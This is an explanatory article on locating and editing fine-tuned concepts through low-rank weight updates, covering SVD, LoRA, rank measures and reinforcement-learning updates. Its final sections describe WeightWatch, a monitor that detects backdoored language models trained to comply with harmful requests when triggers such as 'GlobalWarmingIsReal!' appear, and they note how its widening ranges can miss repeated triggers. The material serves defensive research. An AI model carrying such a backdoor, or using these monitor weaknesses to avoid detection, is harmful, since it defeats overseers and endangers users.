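# Using low-rank weight updates to locate or edit a single learned concept in a neural network

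## Weight updates, rank and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a series of layers. Most of what it has learned is stored in the layers' weight matrices, large grids of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is a second, usually much shorter round of training on a narrow set of examples, such as four photographs of one dog, or conversations in which the model complies with harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appears. It changes the numbers somewhat but keeps the network's shape, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a complete record of what changed.

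Researchers have tried to find single learned concepts, such as a particular dog or a secret phrase, in a network's weight updates. If a concept occupies a small and identifiable part of the update, a person can inspect, scale or delete that part, or even write a new one directly. The idea relies on elementary linear algebra, which splits any change to a matrix into simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output.

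### One layer and one rank-one update

The basic unit is the linear layer, y = Wx, where the input x is a vector of length d_in, the output y is a vector of length d_out, and W is a d_out × d_in matrix. If fine-tuning turns W into W′, the weight update is ΔW = W′ − W. For the same input x, the outputs of the old and new layers differ by ΔW x. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts its analysis of fine-tuned language models from this identity. In a running network, the earlier layers have usually changed too, so the fine-tuned layer receives a slightly different input x′. The total difference in output is then ΔW x′ + W(x′ − x), where the first term comes from this layer's own update and the second from changes in earlier layers.

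The simplest update is a rank-one matrix, u vᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is u_i times v_j. Multiplying it by an input x gives u (v·x), where the dot product v·x multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The result is always a multiple of u, and it depends on the input only through v·x, the input's overlap with v. The vector v is the read direction and u is the write direction.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (2, 0), the update ΔW = u vᵀ has first row (1.2, 1.6) and second row (0, 0). For the input (0.6, 0.8), which equals v, the output changes by (2, 0), since 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2. For the input (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, the first entry of the change is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so the layer's output does not change. Most inputs fall between these two cases. For example, (1, 0) has an overlap (dot product) of 0.6 with v, so its output changes by (1.2, 0). The change is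 proportional to the overlap, so an input that only partly resembles v still gets part of the effect.

Doubling u and halving v leaves the matrix the same, so researchers usually scale both to length 1 and record the strength as a separate number, σ. In the example, u becomes (1, 0) and σ is 2.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses this form to connect weight changes with steering, the practice of adding a chosen vector to a network's internal state while it runs. A rank-one update also adds a vector, always along u, but the amount depends on the input.

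### Why training produces rank-one pieces

Training scores the network's output on an example with a single number, the loss L, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The gradient ∂L/∂W lists how fast L changes with each weight. Since y_i is the sum over j of W_ij x_j, a small change in W_ij affects only the output y_i, and does so at the rate x_j. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) x_j, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ.

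The gradient (∂L/∂y) xᵀ is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, or rank zero if either vector is zero. A plain gradient step with learning rate η adds −η (∂L/∂y) xᵀ to W. Its read direction is the input the layer just received, and its write direction is the change in output that lowers the loss fastest. With x = (0.6, 0.8), ∂L/∂y = (−2, 0) and η = 1, the step equals the matrix in the worked example.

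The last layer of a language model, for example, turns a hidden vector h into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. For the usual training loss, the error vector ∂L/∂y is p − e, where p holds the model's probability for each token and e has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) writes the gradient of this layer as an average of such outer products, (p − e) hᵀ, one for each token to be predicted. A step against one of these outer products raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others for any later hidden vector that has a positive dot product with h.

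*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proved that a text of n tokens gives a gradient of rank at most n, because each token contributes one outer product. The rank is lower than n when some of the inputs or error vectors are linear combinations of others. *DAGER* (2024), a method for reconstructing training text from gradients, relies on the same bound for a whole batch. Eight texts of 50 tokens give a rank of at most 400, well below the width of 4,096 that is common in mid-sized language models. But fine-tuning takes many steps, and the bounds add up. After eleven such steps the limit is 4,400, which exceeds the width and so no longer restricts the rank. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient separately, can raise the rank further.

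Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so its update can have full rank. In that case the exact rank is of very little use for describing the update, and the useful measure is how much its rank-one pieces differ in strength.

### Splitting an update with the SVD

The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies a standard set of pieces. It rewrites any matrix as

ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

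with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, read directions that are mutually perpendicular and of length 1, and write directions with the same property. Each term is a singular component. Because the write directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the change in output is the sum of σ_j² (v_j·x)² over all components, as Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, write it out. An input perpendicular to every read direction with a nonzero strength gets no change at all.

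The decomposition also gives the best way to simplify an update. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states the classical theorem that, among all matrices of rank r or lower, the sum of the r strongest components is closest to the original, and that the squared error is the sum of the squared strengths left out. When two components have equal strength, only the plane their directions span is unique, not the directions themselves. Signs are also arbitrary, since flipping both u and v leaves the component unchanged.

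The SVD orders its components by strength, regardless of what they mean. Suppose one group of training examples adds a piece with read direction (1, 0) and write direction (1, 0), and a second group adds a piece with read direction (0.6, 0.8) and write direction (0, 1). The total update has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its singular components have strengths of about 1.26 and 0.63 and read directions of about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), neither of which matches a read direction that training added. The stronger component responds equally to both groups' inputs. So even if training added each concept as one piece, the SVD would recover the pieces separately only if they differed in strength and their read directions and write directions were both close to perpendicular.

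### LoRA

Much fine-tuning now fixes the rank in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes W and learns the update as a product ΔW = BA, where A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and r is small. The layer computes Wx + BAx. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the network behaves like the original. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which anyone who rebuilds ΔW from a LoRA file has to include.

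For example, the attention output matrix in the seven-billion-parameter model that Wang and Veitch studied is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has 16,777,216 entries. A LoRA of rank 8 instead trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 entries, and a LoRA of rank 1 trains 8,192.

At rank 1, the read direction is the single row of A and the write direction is the single column of B. At higher ranks, the update BA does not determine the directions of the individual rows and columns, because the factors BM and M⁻¹A give the same product for any invertible r × r matrix M. Comparable directions therefore have to come from the SVD of BA.

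Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change required for adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". They found that rank one or two sufficed for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, where the full rank is as high as 12,288. This is evidence that a low-rank update can be sufficient, but it doesn't show whether unconstrained training would produce one. The low rank of a LoRA isn't evidence of that either, because the method imposes it.

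### Where the matrices sit

In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from this stream through one linear projection and adding its result back through another. Attention layers move information between positions. Their query and key matrices determine how much each position takes from the others, the value matrix extracts the information to be moved, and the output matrix adds it to the stream. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. An up-projection maps the stream to a wider layer of neurons, and a down-projection maps back to the stream. Many recent models also have a gating matrix. The meaning of a direction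 depends on the matrix. For query, key, value and up-projection matrices, v is a direction in the residual stream. For output and down-projection matrices, u is a direction in the stream and v is a pattern across attention heads or neurons. Zhong and Raghunathan analyse only the output and down-projection matrices, reasoning that these affect the stream directly.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a prompt that a text encoder has turned into one vector per token. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, the prompt acts through cross-attention layers, which compute queries from the image in progress, and keys and values from the prompt vectors. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, noted that the text enters these layers only through the key and value matrices. They found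 that they could teach the model a new subject from as few as four images by training those matrices, together with the vector of a placeholder word where the subject had no name. These matrices are unusually convenient to study because a read direction in such an update is a pattern in the encoded prompt, and the prompt vectors stay the same through all the denoising steps. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX lose some of that convenience because they use joint attention. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that joint attention updates the text vectors alongside the image vectors from block to block, so the keys and values no longer depend on the prompt alone.

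### Finding, changing and proving

Researchers studying these directions have three aims, which they often conflate. The first is to find a part of the network that is related to a concept. The second is to change the concept by editing weights. The third is to prove that the concept is located in the part they found, which requires showing that this part is both necessary and sufficient for the concept.

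Locating a fact in a network does not guarantee that an edit at that location will succeed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the clean internal state at a few layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Then they overwrote the facts with rank-one edits at various layers. The correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8. The mismatch does not appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison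 in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found a rank correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

Changing a behaviour by editing one part of a network also doesn't prove that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch began with 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that an earlier method had identified as carrying truthfulness. Optimised edits at those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning its attention output matrices without restriction, but the same procedure at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads at random and found five that matched the full result, none of which stood out under the earlier method. An edit can evidently install a behaviour in many places, so a successful edit shows little more than that the behaviour can be changed from the place edited. *Scalpel and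 Brush* (2026) makes explicit that an edit must also leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, and that only control queries can establish this.

Both experiments with negative results concerned abilities the model had before it was edited. A fine-tuning update is a better starting point because subtracting all of ΔW restores the original network exactly. Whatever the fine-tuning added therefore depends on the update as a whole. It may also depend on the old weights, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities the original network already had. It is still uncertain whether a small part of the update is enough.

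The hypothesis is that a few singular components carry a concept taught by fine-tuning, so that keeping only those components reproduces the concept, removing them deletes it, and neither operation disturbs much else. Zhong and Raghunathan claim a version of this, that the principal directions of ΔW encode the main capabilities that fine-tuning introduced. Qiu and colleagues assume another version, that the intended concept recurs across the training examples and so affects the leading read directions more strongly than incidental content does.

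The algebra of the gradient makes this somewhat plausible. If a hundred training texts contain the same trigger phrase, the layer's inputs at that phrase are similar, so their outer products add up along nearly one read direction, while those from the varied remainder of the texts spread across many. But anything else the examples share, such as a photographic style or an answer format, accumulates in the same way, and the SVD may mix it with the concept. Examples of a broad trait such as honesty may have little wording in common, so there might be no single input pattern along which their updates accumulate.

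## Measuring how concentrated an update is

If a few singular components encode a fine-tuned concept, a few of the update's singular values should be much larger than the rest. Checking this takes only an SVD of each ΔW, but summarizing the singular values in one number is harder. Researchers have described the updates of fine-tuned language models as both low-rank and nearly full-rank, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

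### Five measures of rank

The square of a singular value is the energy of its component. The energies add up to the sum of all squared entries of ΔW, so component i has the share p_i = σ_i² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares five measures:

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1 per cent of the largest.
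- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of components, taken from the strongest down, whose shares add up to 0.9.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i), where q_i is σ_i divided by the sum of all the singular values, without squaring.
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σ p_i².
- The stable rank is 1/p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest component.

If a matrix's k nonzero singular values are all equal, four of these measures give k, and the 90% energy rank gives about 0.9k. The measures differ when the values are unequal. For example, an update with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a total energy of 100 + 99 = 199.

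| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count | all 100 values are above 0.1 | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | 100 + 80 × 1 = 180, just over 0.9 × 199 | 81 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(4.48) | about 88 |
| Participation ratio | 199² / (100² + 99) | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 199 / 100 | 2.0 |

All five numbers correctly describe the same matrix, which uses 100 directions but has half its energy in one of them. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 11 per cent of the largest value would reduce the count from 100 to 1.

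Stable rank is the most useful of the five when looking for a dominant direction, but it's easy to misread. A stable rank of 2 doesn't mean that two components are enough to describe an update. In the example above, the first two components hold 51 per cent of the energy. They would hold all of it in a matrix with only two nonzero singular values, both equal, which also has a stable rank of 2.0.

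Three of the measures belong to one family, (Σ p_i^α)^(1/(1−α)). At α = 0 it counts the nonzero components, at α = 2 it gives the participation ratio, and as α approaches infinity it approaches the stable rank. For any matrix, the value never increases with α, so a stable rank lower than the participation ratio is not evidence that an update is concentrated. The informative quantity is how far each measure falls below its value for a matrix with no structure.

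### The noise baseline

Even a matrix of random numbers has unequal singular values. If an m × n matrix has independent random entries of typical size s, its total energy is about mns², and its largest singular value is close to s(√m + √n). Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives the stable rank of noise:

mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix, the formula gives a stable rank of a quarter of the width. The query matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, are 896 by 896, so their predicted stable rank is 224. Altaf checked this by subtracting two independent random initialisations of the model and found a stable rank of about 226 for these matrices.

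The same reasoning gives a cutoff for single components. The usual measure of an update's size is ‖ΔW‖, the square root of its total energy. A random matrix of the same size has no singular value much above ‖ΔW‖ (1/√m + 1/√n). *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) explains that values near this cutoff fluctuate a little by chance, and that a value clearly above it indicates structure. In the thirteen pairs of released models that Altaf measured, between 22 and 243 components per matrix were above the cutoff. An ordinary release therefore has far too many non-random components to attribute to a single concept.

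### What Altaf found

Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each article's words scrambled. Every run used the same optimiser settings and made three passes over the same number of tokens, a little under two million per pass. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over its matrices and given as fractions of the maximum rank.

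| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update from instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Update from code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Update from scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
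| Random matrix | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.6% |
| Original weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 2.2% |

The instruction update is more concentrated than noise, although the threshold count, at 97 per cent of full rank, barely shows it. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction holds 4.2 per cent of the energy, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise. On average, the update is also more concentrated than the weights it modifies. Still, nearly all its energy is in the long tail of weaker components. The stable rank was about 8 even in the key matrices, which are only 128 by 896 and where the update was most concentrated.

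The comparison between kinds of text is the more important part of the study. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code were within 0.005 of one another. On SmolLM2-360M they differed by more than a change of random seed could explain, but the instruction update was in the middle, at 0.025, between Wikipedia at 0.020 and code at 0.034. The scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates on both models, with 9 and 21 per cent of the energy in a single direction. A model can learn very little from such text beyond which words are common, and the Qwen model fitted it poorly, with a training loss of 5.4 against 2.2 for normal articles.

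Altaf tested whether the scrambled text had mainly taught the model to favour frequent words. In the last third of the network, the strongest write directions tended to raise the scores of frequent words, with an average correlation of 0.33. The instruction and code updates showed the same tendency, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.19, so favouring frequent words doesn't explain why the scrambled text stands out.

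A second control used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the one people chose. Altaf ran it on 10,000 pairs, then ran it again after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model ranked the chosen answer higher 65 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent, which is chance. Their updates had nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055. The spaces spanned by each update's 16 strongest write directions overlapped by 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical, which is about the same as the overlap of 0.28 between two runs with the real labels.

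This is strong evidence that a concentrated update doesn't show that a concept was learned. After training a backdoor into a model, one should expect a low stable rank even if the model failed to learn the backdoor. The DPO result is narrower than the rest because it comes from one small model that learned the preferences only weakly. A stronger preference signal might leave a clearer trace.

The directions carry somewhat more information than the shape of the spectrum. On SmolLM2-360M, the 16 strongest write directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 between two runs on the same kind of text, by 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different kinds, and by 0.02 between random spaces. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was much smaller, with overlaps of 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of text and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds. Some of the strongest directions evidently appear regardless of the training text, so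 I would not trust a "concept direction" without comparing it with the directions from an unrelated fine-tune of the same model.

In another experiment, Altaf took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into its instruction-following version, kept its singular values, and replaced its directions with random ones. Adding this altered update to the base model cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5 to 5.8 per cent. The real update produces a working assistant that scores 64.5 per cent in its own chat format. All five rank measures are identical for the two updates because their singular values are the same.

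Rank measures were also a poor guide to how many components an edit should keep. The existing method Timber uses the entropy effective rank of ΔW as a cutoff and shrinks every component below it. On Qwen3-0.6B, this left 98.9 per cent of the update's energy unchanged and had no measurable effect on GSM8K. Altaf then used the stable rank as the cutoff and halved the components below it, which changed accuracy by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, which made it equally small, raised accuracy by 3.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, similar large edits seemed to lower accuracy instead. Shrinking some components also makes the whole update smaller, so such an edit should be compared with scaling the whole update down to the same size.

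### Checking the checkpoints

These measurements assume that ΔW is the difference between a model and its actual parent. The instruction-tuned release of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers publish many intermediate checkpoints, came from a checkpoint on a separate branch, not from the main release of the base model, as one would expect. Altaf found a cosine similarity of 0.995 between its weights and that checkpoint's, but 0.00 between its weights and the main release's, which means that those two models are unrelated. The spectrum did not reveal the difference, because the stable rank was 0.077 for the false update and 0.080 for the true one. Computing the cosine similarity takes one line of code. Altaf found values of 0.99 or more for ordinary fine-tunes, and 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist models with much longer further training.

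Rounding can also distort the measurement. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step changes the weight by less than half of that, the result rounds back to the old value, and if every step is that small, the weight never changes. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in bf16 during training, 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed, and the apparent update was an artefact of rounding.

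The remedy is to train with 32-bit weights and count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. In released models, a high count is a reason to interpret the update with caution. About 39 per cent of the entries were zero in the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, and 52 per cent in the reinforcement-learning stage that followed. Only 13 per cent of the components in the first update and 3 per cent in the second were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

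### Why training concentrates updates

Each token contributes a rank-one term to a gradient step, and steps that share an input pattern accumulate along that pattern. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, distinguishes two conditions for a concentrated update. The examples within a step must push in nearly the same direction, and successive steps must point in similar directions. In runs that put more weight on failed answers than on successful ones, the cosine similarity between successive gradients approached 1 from about step 600. The study measures collapse by the top component's share of the energy, which is the reciprocal of the stable rank, so a very concentrated update can also be a symptom of training going wrong.

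There is a theorem for a simplified case. Balzano and colleagues present it for deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without the nonlinear functions that normally separate them. Such a network just multiplies its input by the product W_L ⋯ W₂W₁. The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance), so that training amounts to bringing the product close to a fixed d × d target matrix Φ in squared error;
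- Φ has rank r, far below d;
- every layer starts as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so all its singular values are equal at first;
- training uses plain gradient descent, with or without weight decay (a slight shrinking of all weights at each step).

Under these assumptions, each layer learns only within a space of 2r read directions and a matching space of 2r write directions throughout training. The other d − 2r singular directions stay fixed, and their singular values remain equal to one another, either staying constant or shrinking together. In a simulation with d = 30 and r = 3, six singular values evolved and the other 24 did not change.

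The number 2r comes from the first gradient, which equals cW − A, where c is a constant, W is the layer's matrix, and A is a matrix of rank r. A read direction v merely gets rescaled if Av = 0 and Aᵀ(Wv) = 0. Each condition rules out at most r dimensions, so at least d − 2r remain.

The theorem explains how a simple task can produce a simple change in the weights. It doesn't cover nonlinear networks, the usual loss for language models, optimisers such as Adam, or a pretrained starting point, whose singular values are far from equal. It also assumes that the target has low rank, so it can't be used to determine whether learning a new subject or a backdoor meets that condition. Balzano and colleagues say there is not yet a full theory for nonlinear networks, but they show similar behaviour in image classifiers trained from scratch, where only a small part of the spectrum changes much in the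 second-to-last layer. Altaf's fine-tunes fit the theorem loosely at best, because most of their energy is outside their strong leading directions.

### The first component in reinforcement learning

The boldest claim about concentrated updates concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the first singular component of each matrix's update and added it to the original model, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. In a simple poker game, the fully trained model won 65 per cent of its games, and the model with only the first component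 won 62 per cent.

Later work reports similar results with more components. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) recovered over 95 per cent of full reasoning performance from the strongest 10 per cent of components. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own answers. The strongest 1 per cent of components reproduced 120 and 115 per cent of the gain from training on two mathematics competitions. The share of the gain is a stricter measure than relative accuracy because it excludes what the model could do before training.

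All three studies rescale the part they keep. Cai and colleagues enlarge the first component until it is as large as the whole update was. In reinforcement learning, the component originally had 19.3 per cent of the update's size, so this makes it about five times stronger than training left it. It had under 4 per cent of the update's energy, which is size squared. Both shares are well above noise, since the first component of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about 3 per cent of the size and 0.1 per cent of the energy. But Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that without the enlargement the component would be too weak to have an effect. The experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that the component's direction is sufficient at about five times its trained strength.

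Cai and colleagues think this is specific to reinforcement learning, because the same procedure fails for supervised fine-tuning. Their results suggest another factor. The last column below gives MATH-500 accuracy with only the enlarged first component, relative to the fully trained model.

| Training method | Average size of update | First component's share of size | Relative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
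| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.50% |
| Distillation from a teacher's own answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.50% |

Relative accuracy falls steadily as the update gets larger. It follows the first component's share less closely, since the last method has the second-highest share and the worst result. A relative accuracy of 2.5 per cent is also far below what the untrained model should reach, because the same 8-billion-parameter base model scored 57 to 70 per cent on this test after a tenth of its reinforcement learning. Most likely the enlarged component broke the model. Putting all of a large update's size into one direction may do more damage than doing so with a tiny one. If so, the contrast between training methods is partly due to the size of their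 updates.

Cai and colleagues also tried other strong components one at a time. The first component improved reasoning the most, but several others improved it substantially. Localisation requires a component to be both sufficient and necessary, and the first may be sufficient without being necessary.

Keeping only the first component can also weaken other abilities. Ye and colleagues tested four models trained purely by reinforcement learning. When they kept only the first component of the update and enlarged it, scores fell by 2.6 to 4.5 points in every model on two tests of general knowledge and one of safety. They conclude that the remaining components preserve these abilities. But the enlargement could equally have caused the losses. Adding the first component at its original strength would help to tell the two explanations apart.

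Altaf's critique bears on the claim only indirectly. It shows that a strong first direction is normal for fine-tuning and doesn't identify what was learned. Cai and colleagues have much better evidence because they measured what the direction does when it is added to a model. Altaf didn't test their result, and the one reinforcement-learning update in Altaf's study was mostly too small to distinguish from rounding. Rounding is also a concern for updates with an average size of 0.01 from 16-bit training, where discarding the tail may do little harm because much of it is rounding error. A direct test would repeat the reinforcement learning with random rewards, as a counterpart to the swapped preference labels, and check whether the first component of that update, enlarged in the same way, also improves reasoning.

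## Finding a fine-tuned behaviour in a language model's weight difference

The singular values of an update show how concentrated it is, but not what the model learned. Finding that out requires looking at what the strongest directions do when the model processes text. Zhong and Raghunathan's procedure for this, WeightWatch, requires the fine-tuned model, the model it came from and a supply of ordinary conversations, but none of the fine-tuning data. They use it for monitoring, which means flagging unusual inputs while the model runs, and for auditing, which means working out what fine-tuning taught the model.

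### The procedure

1. In each layer, subtract the original attention output matrix and MLP down-projection from the fine-tuned ones.
2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest write directions, which makes 40 per layer. WeightWatch skips the last three layers for numerical stability, so a model with 32 layers has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream at every token and each of that layer's directions. This is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1.
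4. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own.
5. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include the new value.
6. To interpret a direction, read the conversations that produced its most extreme values.

The monitor checks both ends of the range because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Suppose ordinary conversations give values between −0.12 and 0.20 for one direction, and a prompt with a backdoor trigger gives 0.35. The monitor flags the prompt and raises the top of the range to 0.35, so it may not flag the next prompt with the same trigger. The published detection rates therefore apply to the first appearance of a trigger. A deployed version would have to keep flagged inputs out of the ranges until someone had checked them.

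Zhong and Raghunathan prove a bound on false alarms. If a new conversation comes from the same distribution as the n − 1 recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n along any one direction, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations this is about 5 per cent, or twice that if the user's and the model's ranges count separately. The measured rates are below 1 per cent, probably because an unusual conversation tends to exceed many ranges at once. The bound doesn't hold if the traffic changes, for example when users start writing in a new language.

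### Why these matrices and directions

The write directions of the attention output and down-projection matrices lie in the residual stream, so WeightWatch can compare them with it directly. But the monitor measures the whole stream, including what the original network wrote there. It doesn't measure how active a component is, which only the overlap between the component's read direction and the input to its matrix would show. An alarm therefore means that the input produced unusual activation along a direction that fine-tuning strengthened, but it doesn't prove that the fine-tuned component was responsible.

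The choice of 20 directions per matrix is empirical, and a case study shows that a much smaller number could miss a relevant direction. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model that complied with harmful requests if they contained the string "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They used 313 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and 313 harmless prompts of similar structure. One direction cleanly separated the prompts with the trigger from all the others. It was the twelfth strongest in the attention output matrix of layer 4, so keeping only the top ten would have discarded it.

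Picking that direction out of the roughly 1,160 also requires prompts known to contain the trigger. A monitor in real use has no such prompts, so WeightWatch monitors every direction at once. Its successes show that there is information about a backdoor somewhere among those directions. They don't establish the much stronger claim that one or two singular components carry the backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without the original model, taking the SVD of the fine-tuned weights instead of the weight difference. At a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, this flagged every prompt with a trigger in two of five backdoored models, but only 41, 7 and 6 per cent in the other three, and the last two figures are no better than chance. The researchers suspect that noise left over from the random initialisation of the weights caused the failures. When they subtracted the original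 weights first, detection was near-perfect on all five models.

### Detecting backdoors

The main experiments used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan took two kinds of model from earlier work, LoRA models and models trained on poisoned human preferences with a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves. They recorded the normal ranges on a mixture of two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and UltraChat. In the table, "prompts" are inputs flagged before the model began to answer, and "completions" are those flagged by the end of the answer.

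| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives on ordinary chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
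| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| PPO | one string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Each row for full fine-tuning is an average over 15 checkpoints, and the PPO row is an average over five models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the false-positive rates were between 0.07 and 0.39 per cent.

In the one weak case, any of the words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" triggered the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in ordinary conversations. If a trigger occurs while the monitor is recording normal ranges, the ranges expand to include the backdoor. To check this, they trained another LoRA model with three rare trigger words. The share of prompts flagged rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share of completions flagged rose only from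 67 to 70 per cent. The percentages imply a test set of 99 prompts, so the second difference is three prompts. Common trigger words therefore explain at most some of the weakness. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

WeightWatch generally seems to flag fewer prompts when the fine-tuned model is incoherent. Before producing the results in the table, the researchers fine-tuned models on a smaller, less consistent dataset, which left the models incoherent. WeightWatch flagged 38 to 82 per cent of prompts for these models, depending on the type of trigger. With better training data, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent for the same three types.

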